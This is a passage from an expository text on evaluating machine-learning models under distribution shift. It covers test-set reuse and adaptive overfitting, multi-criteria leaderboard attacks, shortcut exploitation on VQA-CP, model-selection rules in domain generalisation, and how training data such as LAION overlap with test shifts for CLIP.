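Dwork, Feldman and colleagues propose another gatekeeper, Thresholdout, which compares a learner's results on the hidden data and the training data. If the two results are close, it reports only that they are close. This method relies on both samples coming from the same distribution. In a shift test they come from different distributions, so the results differ even without overfitting. The evaluator would first have to give developers an open sample from the shifted distribution.

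The Ladder changes very little when competitors are honest. Blum and Hardt used it to rerun a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and got nearly the same rankings as Kaggle had. They also suggest that ordinary reuse of a test set may do little harm, because a researcher who pays attention to a score only when it clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule.

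### Many scores instead of one

That explanation assumes there is one score to beat, but a suite of shift tests produces many. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the protection can disappear when there is more than one score.

In their set-up, every submission has an error rate on each of *d* criteria, which for a suite could be the *d* shift tests. Users may weight the criteria as they like, since one hospital might care mostly about old scanners and another about unusual stains. In each round the developer submits a model, a user names a weighting, and the evaluator reports only the best weighted error that any submission has achieved so far. Allouah and Duchi ask how large the test set must be for all *k* reports to be accurate, whatever the developer does. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the answer depends on *d*:

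- With any fixed number of criteria, the size needed grows as log *k*.
- Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log *k*, it grows as √*k*.

As the number of criteria increases, the test set size needed to handle adaptive submissions grows exponentially, from the order of log *k* to the order of √*k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. If *k* rises from a thousand to a million, log *k* doubles and √*k* rises about 32-fold. Reporting every submission's score accurately also requires a test set of order √*k*, so at that point reporting only the best score so far no longer helps much. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so we can't use it to tell whether the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C are enough to cause trouble.

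The reason is that with several criteria, a model can set a record without being better overall. Take three classifiers and two hospitals:

| | Error at hospital 1 | Error at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 10% | 90% |
| Second classifier | 40% | 40% |
| Third classifier | 90% | 10% |

The second classifier beats the first if the hospitals count equally (40% error against 50%). The third beats both if only hospital 2 counts. Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence in which each new model beats all earlier ones by a set margin under some weighting of the criteria. With one criterion and a margin of 10 points, the capacity is at most 11, because the error can't fall by 10 points more than ten times, but with *d* criteria it can grow exponentially in *d*.

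An attacker can use such a sequence to learn about the test's hidden answers. He attaches a random answer sheet to each model, which slightly raises or lowers the model's error depending on how well the sheet matches the correct answers. Each model is certain to be the new best under its own weighting, so the Ladder never withholds an error, and the attacker can work out the sheet's accuracy from the published figure. Publishing only the name of the best model doesn't help much either. The attacker can submit two models that are identical except that the sheet's unknown accuracy shifts one model's error, while a known amount shifts the other's. He sees which wins and repeats the comparison with different known amounts to narrow down the sheet's accuracy.

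If users may ask about only one criterion at a time, the number of possible records grows in proportion to *d*, and the √*k* dependence appears only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. In the worst case, an evaluator who publishes a separate record for each shift test reveals much less than one who allows any weighted average. Allouah and Duchi also give a mechanism for arbitrary weightings, the Frontier Ladder, which stores a model's errors (with noise) only if they clearly improve the best value under some weighting. It comes close to the theoretical minimum, but that minimum is high when there are many criteria.

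They then attacked archived results from four suites of language-model tests. For each suite, they picked two real models with complementary strengths and built "routers", each of which uses a random rule to send every question to one model or the other. They submitted up to 32,768 routers (2,048 on LiveBench) and combined the rules that looked good into a final router by majority vote. In one version of the attack, they saw a router's overall error only when it was the lowest so far. In the other, they saw a router's error on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. They ran each attack 250 times, each time randomly dividing the questions into a reused part and a held-out part.

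| Suite | Criteria | Score gap in points: task errors / overall error | False winners: task errors / overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.36 / 3.86 | 93.2% / 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.54 / 7.22 | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.62 / 2.00 | 99.2% / 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.93 / 3.48 | 100% / 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.36 / 4.14 | 95.2% / 48.5% |

The gap is the largest difference during an attack between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives the gap's 90th percentile over the 250 runs, so a typical run had a smaller gap. A false winner is a final router that came first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. No final router came first on the held-out questions.

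The mechanism is clearest on HELM Lite, where the attacker who saw task errors received them for an average of 12,964 routers per run, while the attacker who saw only overall records received almost nothing. Chance accounts for some of the gaps, especially on LiveBench, where the reused part had only 204 questions. But both attackers used the same questions and the same random routers, so that kind of chance can't explain the difference between them.

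Ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in normal development. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the resulting gains persist on fresh data.

### Rebuilt test sets and finished competitions

Researchers who have looked for adaptive overfitting in ordinary practice have mostly found little. In the best-known check, Recht and colleagues built new test sets in 2018 and 2019 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image datasets that the field had tested on for years. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could and rescored existing models. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises the results, in which accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. The models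 stayed in nearly the same order, and their new accuracy was close to a linear function of their old accuracy.

Fregonara and colleagues report that the main explanation is a small unintended shift between the old images and the new ones. This fits the results better than overfitting does, although falls that large look like overfitting. If years of reuse had fitted models to the old images, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most and slipped down the ranking, but the models kept their order.

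In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Throughout each competition, entrants see a public ranking based on one test set. Kaggle then uses a separate test set once to determine the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* had earlier cited Kaggle's competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting, but it relied on individual contests and discussions on Kaggle's blog and forums. The later, systematic comparison deserves more weight.

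One explanation is that models for the same task make similar predictions, as Mania and colleagues argued in 2019. Suppose two classifiers are both 90% accurate and are scored on 10,000 patches. If their errors were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on about 1,800 patches, and the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. If this happened on only 400 patches, the standard deviation would be 0.2 points. Similar candidates therefore leave a developer less chance variation to select on. Random answer sheets leave much more, since any two of them disagree on about half the patches.

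### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by using test data to choose a network's settings, which textbooks forbid. They took eight kinds of network for each of five datasets, two of images or image-like signals and three of text. In each run they trained a network with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed. They then picked the best combination twice, once by its score on validation data and once by its score on test data. The inflation is the difference between the test scores of the two picks. They did 30 runs for each network, training 36,000 models in total.

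| Dataset | Test examples per run | Average inflation in points, by network | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% |
| CoLA (grammar) | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D (digit-like signals) | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% |
| RTE (textual entailment) | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% |

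The inflation was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of network and dataset, but small. The average inflation was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of the network's accuracy in 20 of 24 cases on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC, and in 15 of 16 on the other two datasets. Where there was no inflation, both methods had nearly always picked the same settings. Tuning every network on the test data left the rankings unchanged on three datasets and swapped one pair of adjacent networks on each of the other two.

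The comparison with run-to-run variation slightly understates the effect of test-set tuning, because random variation averages out over many runs while test-set tuning always inflates scores. The rankings also held only because every network was tuned the same way. On MRPC, the second-best network after test-set tuning (87.1%) would have beaten the best network after honest tuning (86.2%).

The settings were random, so no combination depended on an earlier score. The experiment therefore measures the slow inflation from picking the best of 30 attempts, but not the effect of a developer using each score to decide what to try next, which Fregonara and colleagues list as a limitation. They also studied one search at a time, whereas results on a popular benchmark reflect the choices of many research groups over years. The rebuilt test sets and the Kaggle study do cover that kind of use.

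### Preserved rankings and lost passes

Most of this reassurance is about rankings, but a pass depends on the error rate itself. Fregonara and colleagues also scored their CIFAR-10 networks on 2,000 images from the rebuilt test set. The honestly tuned networks' average accuracies ranged from 92.3% to 95.4% on the original images and from 83.8% to 88.8% on the rebuilt set. Only two adjacent networks swapped ranks, but with an error threshold of 10%, all eight networks pass on the original images and fail on the rebuilt ones.

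Test-set tuning explained almost none of the drop in accuracy. It had raised the original scores by 0.12 points on average, and that advantage vanished on the rebuilt set, where accuracy was nearly 8 points lower for both methods of tuning. For someone relying on the same-shift claim, the bigger danger here was that the "fresh data from the same distribution" came from a slightly different one, even though its collectors were trying to copy the original.

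The evidence from practice also covers only some of the ways evaluators use suites. The rebuilt image sets and the tuning experiment each involve a single accuracy on data meant to resemble the training data, and the Kaggle study covers competitions with one public ranking each. None of them examined developers who follow a dozen shift scores at once, which is the setting of Allouah and Duchi's theorem. Developers who choose models using shifted test data can also fit the shift itself, which is a separate problem from fitting the test sample.

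Test sets for real shifts are also often smaller than they look. In the table above, inflation was lowest on the dataset with the most test examples. The fourth hospital has only ten slides, so a developer who tunes on its score may make gains that don't carry over to an eleventh slide from there. The evaluator can check for this by holding back some whole slides from that hospital, not just patches, and scoring only the final classifier on them, once.

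## How methods come to exploit the way a shift was made

A developer can tailor a method to a shift without overfitting to the test sample. If a learner has picked up how the test data differ from the training data, or its developer has built that knowledge in, the learner's score will hold on any amount of fresh data from the same shift, so rebuilding the test set or holding back half of it won't reveal the problem. The best-documented case is in visual question answering, where a system receives an image and a question about it and chooses an answer from a list of a thousand or more.

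### The VQA-CP dataset

In visual question answering, human annotators write the questions, and their habits make many answers easy to guess. For example, the answer to most questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?" is "yes". A network can therefore answer many questions correctly from their wording while barely using the image.

In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP (for "changing priors") to penalise this shortcut. They sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words. They then grouped the questions by type and correct answer and assigned whole groups at random to training or test, while making sure that most words in the test questions also appeared in training. An answer that is common after a given opening in training therefore tends to be rare after it in the test, so a network that guesses from the opening words does badly.

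Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined the methods that researchers had published for VQA-CP and found three practices that defeat its purpose:

- Almost all the methods relied on knowing how the test differs from training. Some even used the question-type labels that had served to divide the data.
- VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost all researchers used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training.
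- To check that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers retrained it on VQA v2 and scored the retrained copy.

The first practice works because of how the data were divided. VQA v2 assigns questions to training or test at random, whereas VQA-CP assigns them by question type and answer. A question's presence in the VQA-CP test set is therefore a clue to its answer. A learner should estimate P(answer | question, image). Many of these methods in effect estimate P(answer | question, image, question type, *being in the test set*), and no user of such a system will have that last piece of information.

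### Random answers that beat the published methods

Teney and colleagues built some deliberately useless baselines to measure how much the clue is worth.

The simplest baseline counts how often each answer follows each type of question opening in training, then draws answers at random with probabilities inversely proportional to those frequencies. If 80% of the training answers after some opening are "yes" and 20% are "no", it answers "no" 80% of the time. It uses only the opening words, not the image. A second baseline takes an ordinary trained network, removes the highest-scoring answer to each question and gives the next one. The third, which is more like the published methods, pairs training questions with random images and penalises the network for giving the correct answer a high score when the image doesn't support it. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty.

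| Accuracy (%) | Shifted test: yes/no | Shifted test: number | Shifted test: all | Held-out training data: yes/no | Held-out training data: all | Retrained on VQA v2: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, training frequencies | 25.87 | 9.27 | 10.44 | 70.10 | 37.62 | 31.98 |
| Random, inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 31.81 | 55.36 | 24.35 | 27.52 |
| Trained network | 42.98 | 12.18 | 38.82 | 79.45 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
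| Network, top answer masked | 82.44 | 27.63 | 40.61 | 44.12 | 30.90 | 31.84 |
| Network, random-image penalty (λ = 12) | 83.89 | 41.60 | 55.37 | 64.22 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

The best published scores in the comparison were 72.78% on yes/no questions and 31.12% on number questions. Inverted random guessing beats both. It gets almost none of the remaining questions right, because they have too many plausible answers. But a simple classifier can tell with more than 99% accuracy which kind of answer a question needs, so one could use these guesses for the yes/no and number questions and a real network for the rest.

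Masking the top answer nearly doubles the network's yes/no accuracy on the shifted test, from 42.98% to 82.44%, but cuts it from 79.45% to 44.12% on held-out data from the training distribution. (The accuracies before and after masking can add up to more than 100% because the scoring can credit more than one answer, and because each version was stopped at its best point on the test set.) Accuracy on the shifted test rises because masking stops the network from giving the answers that training made most likely, which are usually wrong on that test, and not because the network interprets images any better.

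All of these scores would hold up on new questions divided in the same way. The same-shift claim is true even of a random guesser, which would pass a yes/no threshold of 20% error. Teney and colleagues call the episode an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." VQA-CP accuracy was a reasonable sign of visual reasoning until developers began trying to raise it, because inverting the training answers was easier than improving visual reasoning.

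A low score on VQA-CP is still informative. The 2025 survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* presents the dataset as a controlled testbed where performance drops directly reveal shortcut learning, and the ordinary network's drop on yes/no questions suggests that it relied on the wording. But a method may score high by using the same shortcut in reverse.

### Why retraining hid the loss

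Researchers checked whether their methods hurt performance on ordinary data, but they tested a different copy of the model. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. Inverting an even split leaves it even, so a method that inverts the training frequencies has little effect there.

For the random guessers, inverting the frequencies lowers yes/no accuracy by nearly 15 points on data held out from VQA-CP's training set, but by only 1.4 points (from 65.55% to 64.11%) when both guessers take their frequencies from VQA v2. The random-image penalty lowers the network's overall accuracy by 10.5 points on the held-out data, but by only 2.7 after retraining. The masked network does very badly in both cases because it discards its best answer whatever it trained on.

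Teney and colleagues recommend setting aside 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions and scoring the same trained model on both those and the shifted test. They also recommend analysing the questions that are neither yes/no nor number questions, because guessing helps little there. The penalty with λ = 12 raises shifted accuracy by 16.5 points overall, but by only a quarter of a point on these questions. A milder penalty of λ = 5 gains 2 points on them and loses about 2 on the held-out data. The 2-point gain may be a real improvement in generalisation, but it is far smaller than the overall gain of 16.5 points.

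### The same methods on other shifts

If a method has learned to use images, it should also do better when the shift breaks some other shortcut. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, tested this by building nine shifted test sets from VQA v2, one for each of nine possible shortcuts, such as guessing from the question type, a keyword or an object in the picture. For each set, they grouped the test questions by the relevant cue and kept the ones with rare answers. They left the training data in its natural proportions.

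The study compared an ordinary network, UpDn, with versions of it treated with LMH or SSL, two methods designed to remove shortcuts. It also tested LXMERT, a larger network that other developers had pretrained on many images and texts.

| Accuracy (%) | VQA-CP | New question-type set | Average of nine new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.57 | 32.43 | 46.80 |
| UpDn with LMH | 52.01 | 33.36 | 45.85 |
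| UpDn with SSL | 57.59 | 31.41 | 45.62 |
| LXMERT | 47.19 | 36.46 | 53.70 |

LMH gains more than 10 points on VQA-CP and SSL gains 16, but both fall slightly below the untreated network on average across the new sets. The question-type column is especially telling, because that set targets the very shortcut that VQA-CP was designed to break. LMH keeps less than a point of its gain there, and SSL loses a point. LXMERT, which had no special treatment, comes behind both treated networks on VQA-CP and ahead of them on all nine new sets. (Pretraining raises the separate question of whether a network has already seen data like the test.)

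The nine sets are not independent tests, since 79% of the questions in the question-type set also appear in one of the object sets. Si and colleagues also selected models differently on the two benchmarks, using the shifted test set for VQA-CP and ordinary validation data for the new sets. Under ordinary validation, SSL came out 1.18 points behind the untreated network. When they selected models on the new shifted test sets instead, SSL came out 0.24 points ahead, but even this more generous rule recovers almost none of the 16 points.

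Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan found a similar pattern outside question answering. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021), they compared methods that receive labels for a known source of bias during training. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where hair colour is correlated with gender, three of these methods averaged 87 to 89% accuracy across the groups, against 80% for a standard network. They then built a digit-recognition task with seven misleading cues, including background colour, texture and position, and gave the methods labels for one cue at a time. The same three methods scored 27 to 39%, below the standard network's 42%. They relied less on the labelled cue but still exploited the others. Even with labels for several cues at once, none of the three matched the standard network.

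### Three ways to choose settings

A VQA-CP developer who tries many values of λ and keeps the one with the best shifted score will end up exploiting the inversion, whether or not they intend to. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced LMH in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They say they used the test set to choose a setting because they had no validation data with a related shift, and they call this an important caveat.

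Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete until its designer says how to choose its settings. Their DomainBed suite compares three rules for choosing them, which give the developer different amounts of information about the test domain.

1. **Training-domain validation.** The developer holds out part of each training domain, pools the held-out parts and picks the settings that score best on them. She learns nothing about the test domain, and the rule assumes that it resembles the training domains.
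2. **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.** She trains once for each training domain, leaving that domain out and scoring the model on it, and picks the settings with the best average. She then retrains on all the domains. She learns how settings cope with the differences among her own domains, which help only if the test domain differs in similar ways.
3. **Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection. She picks the settings that score best on labelled data from the test domain itself. Besides limiting her to 20 looks per method, DomainBed doesn't let her use them to decide when to stop training.

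Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods, including plain training, under all three rules. They gave every method the same network designs and the same number of random settings, and repeated the whole study three times.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain training, average of 7 datasets | Best other method, average | Plain training, Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
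| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat plain training by more than a point on average under any selection rule, although specialised methods had seemed to make steady progress in earlier work. The gains vanished only partly because every method was now subject to the same selection rules. DomainBed also used larger networks and more data augmentation than most earlier work, which strengthened the plain baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that some of the older methods might beat that baseline if they had the same networks and augmentation.

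Colored MNIST isolates the effect of the selection rule. Invariant risk minimisation beats plain training by 11.7 points when the developer can use the test domain to choose a model, and does slightly worse when she validates on the training domains. The method can evidently produce a network that depends less on colour, but the developer won't select that network using validation data in which colour predicts the label. This dataset also accounts for all of the method's small lead in the oracle average (69.2% against 68.9%). On the other six datasets, the method averages nearly two points less than plain training.

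Some methods can still beat plain training. Wiles and colleagues later compared 19 approaches, training more than 85,000 models, and found that pretraining and data augmentation often gave large gains. But the best approach varied with the dataset and the shift, and they found no easy way to predict which it would be.

### Why shifted tests are more exposed to selection

When test data come from the training distribution, validation and test accuracy estimate the same number, so a developer who uses the test data to select a model gains only from chance. This gain averaged 0.1 to 2.8 points in the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues.

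Settings that maximise accuracy on held-out training data may do poorly on a shifted test, and vice versa. Teney and colleagues argue that this makes selecting on the test set more dangerous. Using no random-image penalty gives the best accuracy on held-out training data, but a penalty of λ = 12 gives the best accuracy on the shifted test, a gain of 16.5 points. Even a much larger test set would not reduce that gap, because sampling error did not cause it.

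Shrestha and colleagues measured how much the choice of validation data matters by varying it continuously. If *p_g* is group *g*'s share of the training data and Acc_*g* is the accuracy on that group, they scored each candidate network by

Acc(α) = Σ_g *p_g*^α Acc_*g* / Σ_g *p_g*^α

The value of α sets how much each group counts when a network is selected. With α = 1 the groups count as they do in training, with α = 0 they count equally, and with a negative α the rare groups count most. Each method was trained with nine combinations of settings, and a network was selected at each of seven values of α between −1 and 2. On CelebA, the three methods that had beaten the standard network also varied most with α in their accuracy on blond men, the rarest group. Their advantage depended partly on the developer knowing which mixture of groups the test would contain.

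Recent work still finds the gap, although its size varies a good deal.

- *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) combined three techniques for handling new domains. In one of its two scenarios, they gained 2.0 points over plain training when source data chose the point at which to stop, and 7.6 when target data chose it from the same training runs.
- *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested networks on unfamiliar combinations of familiar attributes. Ordinary validation fell 9.26% short of oracle selection on average, yet was usually a better guide than validating on a combination held out from training.
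- *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found that more training data make the problem worse. As the training set grows, ordinary and shifted tests increasingly disagree about how large a network should be, and from about a million examples the disagreement matters for selection.

DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out rule, an obvious remedy that chooses settings by how well they do on held-out training domains, did worse than simple pooled validation. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried a more careful version. His rule keeps the 16 best of 64 settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the best consistency score, which is the average accuracy across held-out training domains minus the standard deviation. He designed the rule on two image datasets and froze it before using two others. Across the 14 target domains in those other datasets, it beat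 pooled validation by 0.097 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It won in five domains and lost in nine, even though every setting it chose had a better consistency score on the training domains than the pooled choice did.

Zaveri also points out that target data can leak more subtly, through the design of a selection rule. A developer may apply the rule without using target data, but its designer may have shaped it after seeing target scores on the same benchmark. In a retrospective test of ten candidate rules, Zaveri chose the best on three datasets and scored it on the fourth. On average, the chosen rule did 0.425 points worse than pooled validation. The study used one type of pretrained network and short training runs, so it doesn't rule out a better rule, but a new rule needs testing on datasets that its designer didn't use to develop it.

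### When the developer may know the shift

Researchers still disagree about whether selecting on the test domain (oracle selection) is cheating. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensors, relies mainly on training-domain validation and warns that oracle selection leaks test information. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) and *PEER pressure* (2025) both used test-domain data to choose settings, citing earlier work that did the same. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends the practice as more realistic, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without validating it on at least a little data from the setting where it will be used.

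That defence is sound when the tested shift is the one that will occur in deployment. Suppose a developer is selling the tumour classifier to the fifth hospital and has 200 labelled patches from there. She should use them to choose settings. She might also know that the hospital's stain is paler and lighten her training images to match. If she then scores the classifier on slides from that hospital that she hasn't used, the result still supports the same-shift claim, which is the one her customer cares about. This defence doesn't apply to the VQA-CP methods, because no one expects to deploy a system where people's questions have the opposite answers to those in its training data.

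But labelled target data can also be used for training. Adding a single slide from the fifth hospital to the training data raised accuracy there by about 12 points, so a method that needs target labels to choose its settings should be compared with simply training on those labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the same point about cartoons, arguing that anyone who wanted to classify them in practice would collect a few labelled examples.

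That test doesn't support the same-family claim. The developer chose the classifier partly by using data from the fifth hospital, so a pass there can't count as a random draw from the population of hospitals. Using knowledge of the population as a whole doesn't cause this problem. If she knows that stains vary everywhere and trains on artificially varied stains, she can still get evidence for the same-family claim by testing at hospitals she didn't use. If she plans to tune the classifier on 200 local patches wherever she sells it, she can test that whole procedure at freshly drawn hospitals, tuning on some of each hospital's slides and scoring on the rest. Passes are then evidence of how often the classifier will work after local tuning, and the claim doesn't cover hospitals that can't supply the 200 labels.

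## When the training data already contain the test shift

The same images can be a shift test for one learner and an ordinary test for another. Foggy photographs are a shift for a network trained only on clear ones, but not for a network trained on a large part of the public web, where foggy photographs are common. This can happen even if no test image leaked into the training data and no developer looked at a test score.

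The second network's pass in fog still supports the same-shift claim, because the network will go on recognising objects in fog. But the pass is weak evidence about conditions that its training did not cover. Overlap between the training data and the test shifts can also make a count of passes misleading. If the web contains more data like the public suites than like the domains a web-trained learner will meet later, those suites are an unusually easy sample of the population of shifts.

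### Distance between augmentations and corruptions

Developers often use data augmentation, randomly altering training images so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. If they plan to test on ImageNet-C, they usually leave its 15 corruptions out of the augmentations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this precaution may not be enough. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 photographs with one basic kind of augmentation, then tested it on photographs with motion blur. None had trained on motion blur, but those trained on geometric changes, such as sideways shifts, did much better than a network trained on clean images, while those trained on colour changes did not. The augmentation procedure overlays several altered copies of an image, which look like blur when they are slightly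 misaligned.

To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues take a network trained with only default augmentation and use its last hidden layer, which turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, f̂(*x*). They describe a transform *t* by how far it moves those numbers on average over a fixed sample of images:

f(*t*) = average over *x* of [f̂(*t*(*x*)) − f̂(*x*)]

Two transforms are similar if their values of f are close, even if they alter the pixels in quite different ways.

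An augmentation scheme produces many different transforms, so there is more than one way to define its distance from a corruption. One could compare the average of f over the scheme with the average over the corruption. Mintun and colleagues instead propose the minimal sample distance, which is the gap between the average corruption and the *nearest* augmentation in a large random sample *A* from the scheme:

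minimal sample distance = min over *a* in *A* of ‖f(*a*) − average f of the corruption‖

They justify this choice with another small experiment. They trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright pixels over the image, and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noisy images, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the mixture contained almost no noise. They attribute this to networks' ability to memorise rare examples. If one image in a hundred has impulse noise, a network still sees about 500 noisy images in each pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, even though the average augmentation is close to pure motion blur. Those 500 images hardly change the average, but they do affect the distance to the nearest sample. Likewise, a broad augmentation scheme can occasionally come close to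 many corruptions even though its average is close to none of them.

The main experiment used nine basic transforms, five geometric and four of colour. Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of these transforms. For each of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions, they compared the networks' errors with the distance in feature space between the corruption and the transforms used in training. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15. Brightness was one of the exceptions, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs that the feature space represents it poorly.

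Published augmentation methods followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, was close to the noise corruptions, as expected, but also to "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels. A developer who excluded corruptions by name would probably have missed the similarity to glass blur.

### Ten corruptions unlike the old ones

If similarity to the test corruptions explains the gains, the gains should shrink on corruptions unlike those in the test. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C in their feature space. They set the severities so that a network with default augmentation made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods did. They made a second set for CIFAR-10 in the same way.

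| Training method | ImageNet: old / new error (%) | Gain kept | CIFAR-10: old / new error (%) | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1 / 57.7 | | 27.0 / 27.1 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 / 55.7 | 65% | 19.4 / 21.0 | 80% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 / 55.8 | 33% | | |
| AugMix | 49.2 / 52.4 | 60% | 11.1 / 16.0 | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 / 56.6 | 13% | 17.0 / 23.8 | 33% |
| ANT | 48.8 / 53.9 | 41% | | |
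| DeepAugment | 46.6 / 51.0 | 58% | | |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 / 48.3 | 55% | | |

"Gain kept" is a method's improvement over default augmentation on the new corruptions, divided by its improvement on the old ones. Every method kept some but not all of its gain. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were level on ImageNet-C but more than four points apart on the new corruptions.

The new set does not seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also scored five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, and their errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points. (The ANT and DeepAugment networks are ready-made ones with different training settings, so their comparison with the default is less clean.)

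Some of the remaining gains may also come from similarity between corruptions. Every method improved considerably on a corruption called blue noise sample, which is conceptually much like impulse noise even though the two are far apart in the feature space. With that corruption and a checkerboard pattern excluded, the error is 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, compared with 57.4% for default augmentation. AugMix still does about three points better, at 54.3%.

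Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on ImageNet-C to indicate general robustness. On these figures, they were about half right for the best method and almost entirely wrong for Patch Gaussian. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating the augmentations as a training set of transforms and the corruptions as a test set. On that view, both sets are tiny, with around ten basic transforms for training and 15 corruptions for testing, and a developer should hold back some dissimilar corruptions for a final test.

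### What CLIP had seen

A developer who trains on web images doesn't choose what the data cover. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression artefacts.

The most careful work on this problem concerns CLIP, a network OpenAI introduced in 2021 that learns from web images and their captions. CLIP does very well on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of sketches, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Both datasets were shift tests for networks trained on ImageNet's photographs. In two studies, overlapping teams trained CLIP from scratch on parts of LAION to find out whether the two datasets were also shift tests for CLIP.

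In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first compared CLIP's accuracy on test sketches with how closely each sketch matched an image in LAION. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their features in an existing CLIP network. CLIP correctly labelled 35% of sketches whose nearest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with near copies in LAION.

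For each test sketch, they then found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This left the sketches no closer to the web data than to ImageNet. The deletion removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. They would have expected about 14% from a network trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. A similar deletion for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that test set from 72.9% to 69.5%. They concluded that close matches contributed to CLIP's success but could not explain most of it.

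However, deleting the training images closest to a test sketch of a dog leaves many sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed the whole style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mostly by whether fine texture had survived, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the threshold so that 98% of the images classified as natural were natural, which gave them 57 million images. The classifiers also showed that, even after the earlier study's deletions for six test sets were combined, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

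They compared training sets of equal size, using test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them and none on natural images. Training on a set with 13 million renditions restored the accuracy. That set lacked ambiguous images, as the natural-only set did, so renditions alone were enough. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. From 4 million to 57 million training images, the natural-only networks had about 0.4 times the accuracy of networks trained on random LAION samples on most of the rendition tests.

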